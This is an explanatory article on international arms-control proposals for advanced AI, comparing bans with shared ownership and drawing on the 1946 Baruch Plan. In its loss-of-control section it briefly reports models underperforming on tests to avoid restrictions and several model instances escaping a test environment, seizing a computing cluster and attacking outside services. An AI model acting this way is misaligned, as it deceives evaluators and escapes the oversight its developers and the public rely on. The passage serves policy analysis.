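# International arms control for advanced AI: preventing a monopoly or preventing the capability

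## What an agreement on advanced AI would limit

Proposals for international arms control of advanced AI would have states agree to limit who may develop the most capable systems, or how far anyone may develop them, and verify one another's compliance. No such agreement exists yet. The United States and China opened talks on AI in 2026 but have not agreed to any verified limit. The proposals borrow from treaties on nuclear weapons and restrictions on dangerous biological research. Supporters fear that developers might lose control of a very capable system, or that a single state or company might use one to gain lasting dominance.

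AI capabilities grew quickly during 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed task length doubling every four months, and its update shows some capabilities still growing exponentially. Models' judgment is improving more slowly, and when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

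### From chips to a working model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each small processing unit in a neural network acts on the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred independent experts, describes how developers produce these weights in two stages. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that a computer can confirm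 as correct. Post-training needs less computing and more human labour than pre-training. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running the finished model is called inference. Every answer takes some computing, and "reasoning" models use more because they write out intermediate steps first. Developers also wrap models in software that supplies memory, a web browser and other tools, which turns a model into an agent that can pursue a goal with little supervision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress used to come mostly from larger pre-training runs, but since January 2025 it has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing during inference. This shift complicates arms control because giant pre-training runs are the stage that outsiders can most easily notice.

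Weights are also easy to move. Anyone who copies the file has the model, and a developer who publishes the weights cannot recall them. Even without the file, a competitor can train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a technique called distillation; some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation spreads existing capabilities but does not advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to start from. For an arms control regime, preventing a model from being built is therefore much easier than containing it afterwards.

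The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common unit for the chips is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, worked out what sixteen H100s could do. These cost about $500,000 in 2025. With low-precision arithmetic, and with the chips busy half the time, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so:

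- 10^22 FLOP takes them about a week;
- 10^24 FLOP takes them about two years.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. On the same assumptions, sixteen chips would need two centuries for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and a hundred thousand chips would need about twelve days.

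People worry about a model's abilities, and its FLOP count is only a proxy for them. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability itself, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, whereas anyone planning a training run can estimate its operations in advance. The relationship between operations and capability also changes over time, because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

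### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks. Neither term has an agreed test. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues define ASI as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could apply that definition in time, so the draft adds a legal presumption that unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits is an attempt to build ASI, whatever the developer says it is for.

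AGI matters to such a treaty mainly as a step toward ASI. A system that could do the work of AI researchers might shorten the path from AGI to ASI to months or a few years, so the draft aims to halt progress before such a system exists. Some acceleration has already begun. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate.

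On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, points out that the order gives the new term the same legal definition that AI already had. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. In an American government document, the term may thus refer to a translation program, so treaty negotiators who want to limit superintelligence in the older sense will have to define it.

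### Losing control of a capable system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "loss of control" as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need abilities that let it undermine oversight, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

One reason an AI system might do something nobody asked for is that training rewards behaviour without determining which goal produces it. Researchers once trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that location, which during training looked the same as learning to collect the coin. The mistake was harmless in a game, but a similar one could stay hidden until it caused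 harm in a system that can plan and recognise when people are testing it. Some experiments show early signs of these abilities. In them, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, describes how a model with a harmful tendency could end up in charge of developing its successors. A company hands more and more of its AI research to its own models, which improve faster than the company's methods for monitoring them, while competitors press it to spend on capability first. The nearest thing to a precedent came in July 2026, when several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

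Scher and colleagues expect that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions, would permanently disempower humanity. They think it would plausibly also cause human extinction, either to prevent people from building a competitor or as a side effect of its other activities. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents, drawn from top AI conferences, gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

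Other experts find such outcomes implausible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, and others that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report, whose evidence stops in December 2025, judged that systems of that date could not cause loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. That reason has weakened as models have become able to finish longer tasks. Doubts about models' judgment have held up better. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, whom Newsroom America cites, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, which a system would need to do well to outmanoeuvre its overseers for months. The July incident can support either side of the argument about monitoring, because the test environment failed to contain the models but people did find out.

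### One actor's lasting dominance

Fear of dominance assumes instead that the system does what its owner wants. The owner might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else can resist it. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the crucial step is that the owner uses this advantage to forcibly stop every other AI programme, after which nobody can catch up.

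IFP describes a path a company might take, in which a leading developer automates its research and keeps the best results for internal use, widening the gap between its own models and those the public can buy. It could use that lead to gain economic power or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), such a company might acquire intelligence analysis and cyberweapons of a kind that only states have had, without the checks that democratic states place on them. The same work also considers a coup, which has always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. With highly advanced AI, a small group might not need them.

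A leading country could also make a temporary lead permanent by a slower route. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes such a country buying up rare earths, semiconductor materials and sites for power generation before others recognise their importance. This prospect is dangerous even if the lead never becomes permanent, because if the United States were clearly pulling away, China might see a reason to stop it by force while that was still possible.

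*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the sceptical objection that concentration of power alone does not show that catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Spreading the capability widely is not automatically safe either, since many holders are harder to monitor than a few. IFP calls the risks of concentration "speculative", but notes that companies have often used imbalances of power to cause widespread harm.

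The argument for dominance is probably weakest in its claim that dominance would last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A lead that short becomes permanent only if AI research suddenly speeds up for the leader, or if the leader uses those months to block everyone else. Whether the lead lasts therefore depends heavily on how far AI can automate its own development, as do the fastest routes to loss of control.

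### A limit, a way to check it, and a response to breaches

Any arms-control agreement needs three parts, which take their simplest form in a cap on missiles. The START I treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. To meet that limit, each had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads.

Neither side would have trusted the other's word on this, so the treaty also included ways to verify it. The parties exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared weapons and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of observation. They kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites, where observers might mistake them for civilian rockets. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

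The remaining part of an agreement is the response to cheating. States usually begin with diplomatic complaints, then impose economic sanctions, and may escalate from there. A party to a missile treaty can also start building missiles again, and knowing this is a large part of why the other side complies.

The limits in an agreement have to match what its parties can verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. Proposals for AI often limit things other than intelligence for the same reason, since a state cannot count capability as it counts missiles on a launch site. It can count chips and estimate the operations in a training run. It can also restrict certain kinds of research or require guards around the weights of a finished model.

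AI arms control also leaves less room for error, at least if the aim is to prevent superintelligence altogether. A country that hid ten missiles under START I would have gained very little against an opponent with thousands of warheads, so inspectors could miss a few without serious consequences. Scher and colleagues argue that no one must create a superintelligence even once. The parties to their treaty would have to detect a covert project, meaning AI development that a party or an outsider hides from the regime, before it succeeds. Their warning time would depend on the breakout time, the interval between a decision to break the limit and the moment the forbidden capability exists.

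## Preventing a monopoly and preventing the capability

States could restrain advanced AI with either of two aims. Non-monopolisation aims to keep any state or company from controlling a decisive AI capability alone. Prevention aims to keep everyone, including the parties to the agreement, from reaching a stated capability, either permanently or until they have met set conditions. Scher and colleagues chose prevention for their draft treaty, which must not fail even once.

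Preventing the capability means that no one has it, while preventing a monopoly means only that no one is the sole holder, which allows for several holders or none. A successful ban therefore also prevents a monopoly, but a regime that breaks a monopoly may do nothing to stop the capability from existing.

Counting holders is harder when one project has several owners. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note, proposes "Intelsat for AGI", a project owned mainly by democratic countries and modelled on an international satellite consortium. The project would have at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, so it could slow down for a few months at a critical point without a rival overtaking it. But the plan is also meant to prevent any single country from controlling the superintelligence that follows, which would work only if the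 smaller owners could stop the largest one.

### Where the aims collide

One way to end a monopoly is to add developers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Robinson, Segerie and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group of middle powers, or "bridge powers", build frontier models together to protect their sovereignty, economies and security. If they succeeded, the United States and China would have less power over other countries, but a later ban would have to cover one more frontier developer.

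*AI 2040*, by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, goes much further. Its "Plan A" would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's six authors, defended this in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He thinks it would be terrible for a few company heads, or one president, to control the only armies of highly capable AIs. He also thinks rivals will catch up without a separate policy once research is public and nobody is racing.

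Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal collapsed, such a plan could lead to a faster intelligence explosion, the runaway speed-up that automated AI research might cause. Plan A would hold back software from about 2030 but let companies keep adding chips. The world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033, and about 100 times more again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033, taking two weeks, and about 600 times faster in 2040, taking less than a day. Companies would also have published algorithms that the regime forbids them to use, which a cheat could adopt almost at once. By then, many more companies and countries would own enough chips to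 try.

The factor of five is a forecast, and applying it four times compounds any error. With a factor of three, the speed-up would be 9 times by 2033 and 81 times by 2040, cutting a year to about six weeks and then to four or five days. That is much slower, but it still leaves governments very little time to react. Kokotajlo accepts that the problem is real. One of Plan A's four principles is that progress should be reversible, and if the deal broke down, its parties would destroy the data centres built since the deal. Forethought doubts that governments would go through with something so expensive.

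Sharing can also weaken security while a deal holds. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international institution, the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They want membership open to all states, partly to give states a reason to obey the ban on development elsewhere. But they concede that wide inclusion may weaken security, since each additional member could give more people access to dangerous research. They suggest letting many states take part in the ban and only a few in the most advanced work. That reduces the number of possible leaks but brings back some of the concentration of knowledge that sharing was meant to avoid.

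A ban can succeed completely and still leave one country ahead. Under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, states would stop large new training runs but keep using models they already have and consider safe. Whoever owns the best of those models would keep an advantage, and the treaty would bar everyone else from catching up through large new training runs. Scher and colleagues nevertheless list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Both can be true, because the United States would give up the lead it might have built with further training, while the gap between existing models could last for some time.

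Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a blogger who contributed some writing to the plan, says China has a reason to agree to the deal because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. Forethought sees that improvement as a danger. Before the deal, the United States would hold about 80% of the world's AI computing power and China 8%. Under Plan A, the shares in 2040 would be 35% and 20%, and China would also have all the published algorithms. If the deal then gave way to a race, China would start from a much stronger position, and Forethought thinks a Chinese victory would probably end in a single global dictator. A plan to prevent one monopoly could therefore make another more likely. Forethought still expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

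### Which danger looks larger

People who mainly fear losing control of AI care little about who owns the system, and they see each additional owner as another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has an independent 2% chance of losing control of its system. With one developer the risk is 2%, and with ten it is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Real developers use similar methods, so their failures would not be independent, and a lone developer might be more careless than ten that watch one another. Still, people with this fear will tend to want a ban, or at most one closely guarded project.

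If the fear is dominance, by contrast, an obedient system with a single owner is the most dangerous kind, and more owners would help because each could resist the others. Scher and colleagues estimate that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence. The AI Futures Project likewise expects that even if companies solve the technical problem, a tiny group would control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and that some of the options this gave them would amount to taking over the world.

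A leading state might fear both outcomes for its own sake, for reasons Kokotajlo gives in comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to go off by accident and destroy its owner, and a president cannot easily use it to become dictator at home. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on the people who build them, and that a superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic political struggles. The country that wins the race could therefore lose its democracy, or control of its own future, without a foreign attack.

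Estimates of the first danger vary widely, even among people who take it seriously. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10–25%, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who put it at 20% in 2023. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the world carries out Plan A, and considers every alternative worse. These are personal judgments, and the people who made them were not all answering the same question.

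How much the "dry tinder" matters depends on how likely extinction already seems. Forethought considers someone who thinks the present course is 99% likely to end in human extinction. A plan that might make an intelligence explosion a hundred times faster could hardly worsen that person's expected outcome. For someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion altogether, the same plan could create a new danger.

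People with different fears about AI can still agree to delay its development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A would spread development over perhaps a decade to reduce the risks of losing control of AI and of concentrating power in countries and companies. Scher and colleagues write that a halt would also help against mass unemployment, misuse and international instability, so people who are not worried about misaligned AI might support one. Agreement becomes harder once the parties have to decide who may build what during or after the delay.

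### A break-even calculation

An example with made-up numbers shows how the choice depends on the size of each danger and on how well a ban can be checked.

- q is the chance that the capability escapes control if several parties share it.
- B = 10 is the benefit of sharing it safely.
- C = 1,000 is the loss in a catastrophe.
- K = 5 is the cost of a ban, including the benefits that everyone gives up.
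- r is the chance that someone secretly breaks the ban.
- D = 300 is the loss if someone does, for example because the cheat comes to dominate the rest.

Sharing is worth (1 − q)B − qC, and a ban is worth −K − rD. The ban is better when its value is higher, which is the case when

q > (B + K + rD) / (B + C).

If r is 0.05, the right-hand side is 30/1,010, so a ban is better once q exceeds about 3%. If r is 0.3, the right-hand side is 105/1,010, and the break-even value of q rises to about 10%. With perfect verification (r = 0), the break-even value would be about 1.5%.

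For a government that puts q at 5%, sharing is worth −40.5. A ban is worth −20 if the chance of cheating is 5%, and −95 if it is 30%. The government's fear of losing control is the same in both cases, but it should choose the ban in the first and sharing in the second. Two governments that agree about the danger of AI may therefore favor different policies only because they disagree about whether inspectors would catch a covert project.

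Poor verification strengthens the case for sharing the capability over banning it, because a ban restrains only the parties that obey it. A party that cheats can become the sole holder, creating the monopoly that non-monopolisation is meant to prevent. Under sharing, the other parties would at least have the capability too and could use it to respond.

The model leaves out a good deal, and its most serious fault is that D stays at 300 whatever the value of q. A covert project builds the same dangerous technology as an open one and could also lose control of it, so D should rise with q. Suppose the cheat loses control with chance q, causing a harm of 1,000, and otherwise dominates everyone else, causing a harm of 300. D is then 300 + 700q. The break-even value of q rises only from 3.0% to 3.1% when r is 0.05, but from 10% to 13% when r is 0.3. If someone is certain to break the ban (r = 1),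 the ban would not keep the capability from being built, yet under the original formula it is still the better choice whenever q is above 31%, while under the corrected formula it never is. A secret and hurried project might well be more likely than an open one to lose control, which would push D higher still.

A long ban also leaves more time for cheating. A 3% chance of a successful breach each year becomes about 26% over ten years, so a regime that looks well verified in any one year can have a high r over its lifetime.

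The model also favours sharing unfairly by leaving out the risk that a sharing agreement collapses, perhaps into the fast race that Forethought describes. Poor verification lowers the value of a ban in the model but not the value of sharing, yet inspectors too weak to enforce a ban may also fail to notice that one of several supposedly equal developers has pulled ahead. A fuller model would subtract a term for this risk from the value of sharing. How much that would weaken the case for sharing depends on whether a lead among equals is less dangerous than a lone cheat's lead over states that gave the technology up. It probably is at first, because the other developers start close behind, but an intelligence explosion that lasted only days could erase the difference.

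### Prevention first, sharing later

The calculation also treats q as fixed, although research could reduce it. If people learn to control the technology during a ban, they can share it later at less risk, so several plans pursue the two aims one after the other.

*A Narrow Path* divides this into three phases. In the first, countries pass laws and create institutions meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they build international institutions strong enough to keep those measures from collapsing because of rivalry between states or rogue developers. Humanity develops the science for transformative AI under human control only in the third. Scher and colleagues also treat their halt as temporary. Their possible conditions for lifting it include strong controls on misuse, a globally monitored development project, and a record of several years of solving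 problems in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hausenloy and colleagues combine the two stages in one institution, which would first build models no more capable than existing ones and move on only after proving them safe.

The invented example can show what such a sequence is worth. Suppose q is 10% today, and research during a ban would bring it down to 0.5%. Suppose also that the parties share the capability afterwards if nobody has broken the ban, and get no benefit from it if somebody has. With D back at 300, the choices compare as follows:

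| Chance of cheating (r) | Share now | Ban for good | Ban, then share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −91 | −20 | −15 |
| 0.3 | −91 | −95 | −91.5 |

With good verification, waiting and then sharing is slightly better than a permanent ban and much better than sharing at once. With poor verification, the three options are nearly equal, because the risk of a covert project during the wait cancels almost all the gain from waiting. Research also has to reduce q a great deal, since on these numbers sharing has a positive value only when q is below about 1%.

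The order matters because moving from restriction to sharing is easier than moving back. Forethought makes this argument about hardware. If the world restricts chips first, it can still build more later, though this takes time. But if it builds them first and then finds that it cannot verify their use, it has to destroy many valuable data centres and factories. The argument is stronger for published algorithms, which are as hard to recall as published weights.

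How long the first stage should last is a matter of dispute. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could go on for decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and that it is easier to end a long halt early than to extend a short one. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why Plan A aims for a decade or two instead:

- Agreements break down. The START treaties lasted a few decades, but the last of them expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
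- The plan's forecasters expect inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips. A covert project with the remaining 1.5% might need somewhat more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.
- Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the amount of hardware that a dangerous system needs, until anyone with a few scattered supercomputers could build one.
- Delay also postpones help that AI might give against other threats, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

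The first two reasons apply to any long ban, but the third depends on whether the ban covers research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues would restrict research for this reason. On past trends, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold every year, so ten years of progress would reduce it nearly 60,000-fold, and no limit on the size of training runs could keep up. They also acknowledge that a halt might not last as long as it should. Leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a covert project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

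The proposals also differ on how capable AI may become during the first stage. Scher and colleagues would stop short of automated AI research, whereas Plan A would let capabilities rise under a shared ceiling until the mid-2030s, pause at about the level of the best human experts, and put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed plausibly could in a few years. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may be neither aligned nor controllable, and that more capable ones are more dangerous to create. The disagreement depends on whether some level of AI is both capable enough to solve alignment and weak enough to contain. If no such level exists, Plan A's first stage already brings the danger that the delay was meant to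 avoid.

*Intelsat for AGI* more or less reverses the order. Forethought proposes that the international project start training runs several times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and accepts that this could bring AGI sooner. In return, the project would be far enough ahead of any rival to slow down or stop near the most dangerous stage. The plan's safety depends on the owners using that lead to stop, which they might find hard after spending so much to gain it.

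Any sequence also needs somebody with the authority to decide when each stage ends. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on Plan A, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see one another's computing and threaten to destroy it, but includes almost nothing on how they would decide which uses to permit. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for lifting their ban open to debate. A vague condition may make an agreement easier to sign, but it also lets a state that wants to leave early argue that the condition has already been met.

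### Three designs compared

The main proposals follow three designs. MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would be internationally owned projects. Plan A would keep several developers level with one another. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set a limit that applies to everyone.

| Design | Who may build | What the parties must prove to one another | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally owned project | Only the shared project and its contractors, above an agreed size of training run | No member runs a rival project, and no single member can take over the shared one | A rival gets ahead, one member seizes control, or the project loses control of its own system |
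| Several developers kept level | Companies in several countries, up to a ceiling that rises for all of them together | Each country has declared nearly all its chips, and none of its developers is above the ceiling | One developer secretly pulls ahead, the deal collapses into a race, or someone loses control of a system |
| Universal limit | Nobody above the limit, though smaller and safer systems remain legal | Nobody anywhere is doing training or research that would cross the limit | Anyone crosses the limit, even once |

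The same event can count as a failure under one design but not under another. If two rival governments both broke a universal limit in the same month, prevention would have failed, but neither would have a monopoly. If a shared project built a superintelligence and its owners kept joint control, Intelsat for AGI would have achieved its aim, but a treaty to prevent superintelligence would have failed.

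The arrangements also differ in how hard they are to verify. If developers are kept level, they can tolerate a small hidden stock of chips as long as the transparent projects stay well ahead of anything it could produce. Kokotajlo relies on this when he argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones. Under a universal limit, the transparent projects stop advancing, so even a slow covert project gains on them every year. An international project can also outpace a small covert rival, but its members need a safeguard against one another too. The country that hosts most of the data centres could take them over, and counting chips would not show in advance whether it intended to.

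## One internationally owned project

States that want to prevent any one country from controlling a dangerous technology can own it together. Each member closes its own programme, forbids companies on its territory to start one, and takes a share in a common body that does the work. The ban on separate programmes matters as much as the common body, because without it a member could use what it learns from the joint project at home. If both hold, a joint monopoly replaces a national one, which is an improvement only if no member can direct the common body on its own or take it over.

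Governments first debated such an arrangement in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

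Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, concluded that inspectors could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons while countries ran their own uranium mines and plants. Their plan, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, would have created an Atomic Development Authority to own everything they considered dangerous:

- the world's uranium and thorium, with the mines and refineries;
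- the plants that separate uranium and the reactors that make plutonium;
- all research on atomic explosives.

Countries and companies could still have run research reactors, made radioactive isotopes and, some years later, generated power, using fuel leased from the Authority.

International ownership would have made cheating easier to detect. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner intended, and inspectors would not have to trace all the ore from national mines to check that it was used peacefully. The consultants also expected an organisation that built reactors to attract better scientists than one that only policed others, and those scientists would know what to look for.

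The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, because guards were not expected to stop a country from seizing the plants on its own soil. If one government seized those within its borders, others would have similar ones within theirs. The drawback was that more countries would have the means of making a bomb close at hand. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American plan, thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, while one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months.

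In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the Commission on 14 June, Baruch kept the Authority but proposed swift penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing a plant or obstructing the Authority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can normally veto its decisions, but Baruch wanted no veto to protect a violator.

Baruch also set the order of steps in America's favour. The United States would stop making bombs only once the control system was working and the nations had agreed on penalties. One of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources early on, and the United States could then have withdrawn after giving up very little. The consultants'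 plan had also started with raw materials and set no date for the end of American bomb-making, so Baruch reinforced an existing imbalance. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy them within three months. Only the United States then had any to destroy. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko later said that the Security Council could also impose sanctions under his plan, but he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

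Much of the negotiation was about the veto, although it probably mattered little. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. In December ten members of the Commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice killed it.

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several obstacles would have been enough to make the talks fail. The United States would not give up its bombs without knowing what the Soviet Union was building, but inspections thorough enough to find out would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and believed they had plenty of time before the Soviet Union could build one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb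 project, usually said it would need twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three years after the vote.

Stalin had committed himself in August 1945 to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. By mid-1946 the Soviet and American governments were both negotiating largely for propaganda.

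Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have rescued the plan. Rough military parity is one of the few changes that might have helped, since two equal powers could more easily have found a symmetrical bargain. They warn against drawing too much from a single case, and list ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies develop most of it, its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city, and there is no obvious point at which having more of it stops being useful, whereas a nuclear power gains little from extra bombs once it is sure it can retaliate.

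Joint ownership would also be harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear energy. Uranium had few other uses in 1946, so an unauthorised mine would have been a clear warning. AI chips have lawful uses in every large economy, and a data centre secretly training a forbidden model may look just like one answering customers' questions. A joint AI project would therefore have to police the misuse of lawful equipment, which the consultants hoped to avoid through joint ownership of the mines. States later settled for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which leaves nuclear reactors in national hands.

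### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues revived the idea for AI in 2023. They proposed that states ban training runs above a fixed limit outside the consortium, and suggested 10^24 FLOP. Cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use, so governments could order them to refuse larger jobs. Runs between a lower threshold and this limit would be legal but subject to audits and reporting. Later, the members would keep a directory of AI chips and deny chips, designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules.

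The consortium would work at a single site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, on computers not connected to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate groups, accept checks on their private lives, and promise not to join a similar project afterwards. As evidence that large secrets can be kept, Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and stayed hidden from the public until 1945. But Klaus Fuchs, one of the British scientists on the project, passed information to the Soviet Union, whose government most wanted to copy it.

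MAGIC would begin with narrow scientific systems, such as successors to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Another country can use a scientific discovery at almost no extra cost, so the consortium could share its results with every member. General systems would come later, and if the consortium could not prove its models safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little evidence yet for the safer designs they hope to find. They also see a danger in the search itself, because methods for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest models much more powerful if those methods leaked.

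DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computing as the proposed limit would allow, and the largest runs of 2025 probably took more than a hundred times as much. Hausenloy and colleagues expected algorithms to improve and wanted the consortium to lower the limit accordingly. If algorithms kept improving threefold every year, as they have in the past, a limit of 10^24 in 2023 would have to drop to about 4 × 10^22 by 2026 to stop the same models. Sixteen H100s could do that much computing in about ten weeks at ordinary precision, or about four with low-precision arithmetic. Many firms could buy sixteen chips and avoid using a cloud provider, so the ban would soon depend on tracking hardware.

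Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether states would agree to their plan, and they set no voting rules. Their consortium would have to judge whether a system is safe enough to improve, but they do not specify which governments would make that judgment, even though an enormous amount of money and power would depend on it.

### From satellites to AGI

Intelsat, an organisation that once ran most of the world's international satellite links, is a real example of how states can divide such power. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells its history. In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. It chose a joint one, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War and partly to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mainly rich countries.

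In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. Members invested in the system, paid to use it and shared the returns. COMSAT, a private company set up by the American government, managed it and hired other firms to do the technical work. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system. This gave the United States 60.1% at the start, and the agreement guaranteed that the American share would never fall below 50.5%.

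Even so, the United States could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. For some, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but could not stop it if those three sided with the United States. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

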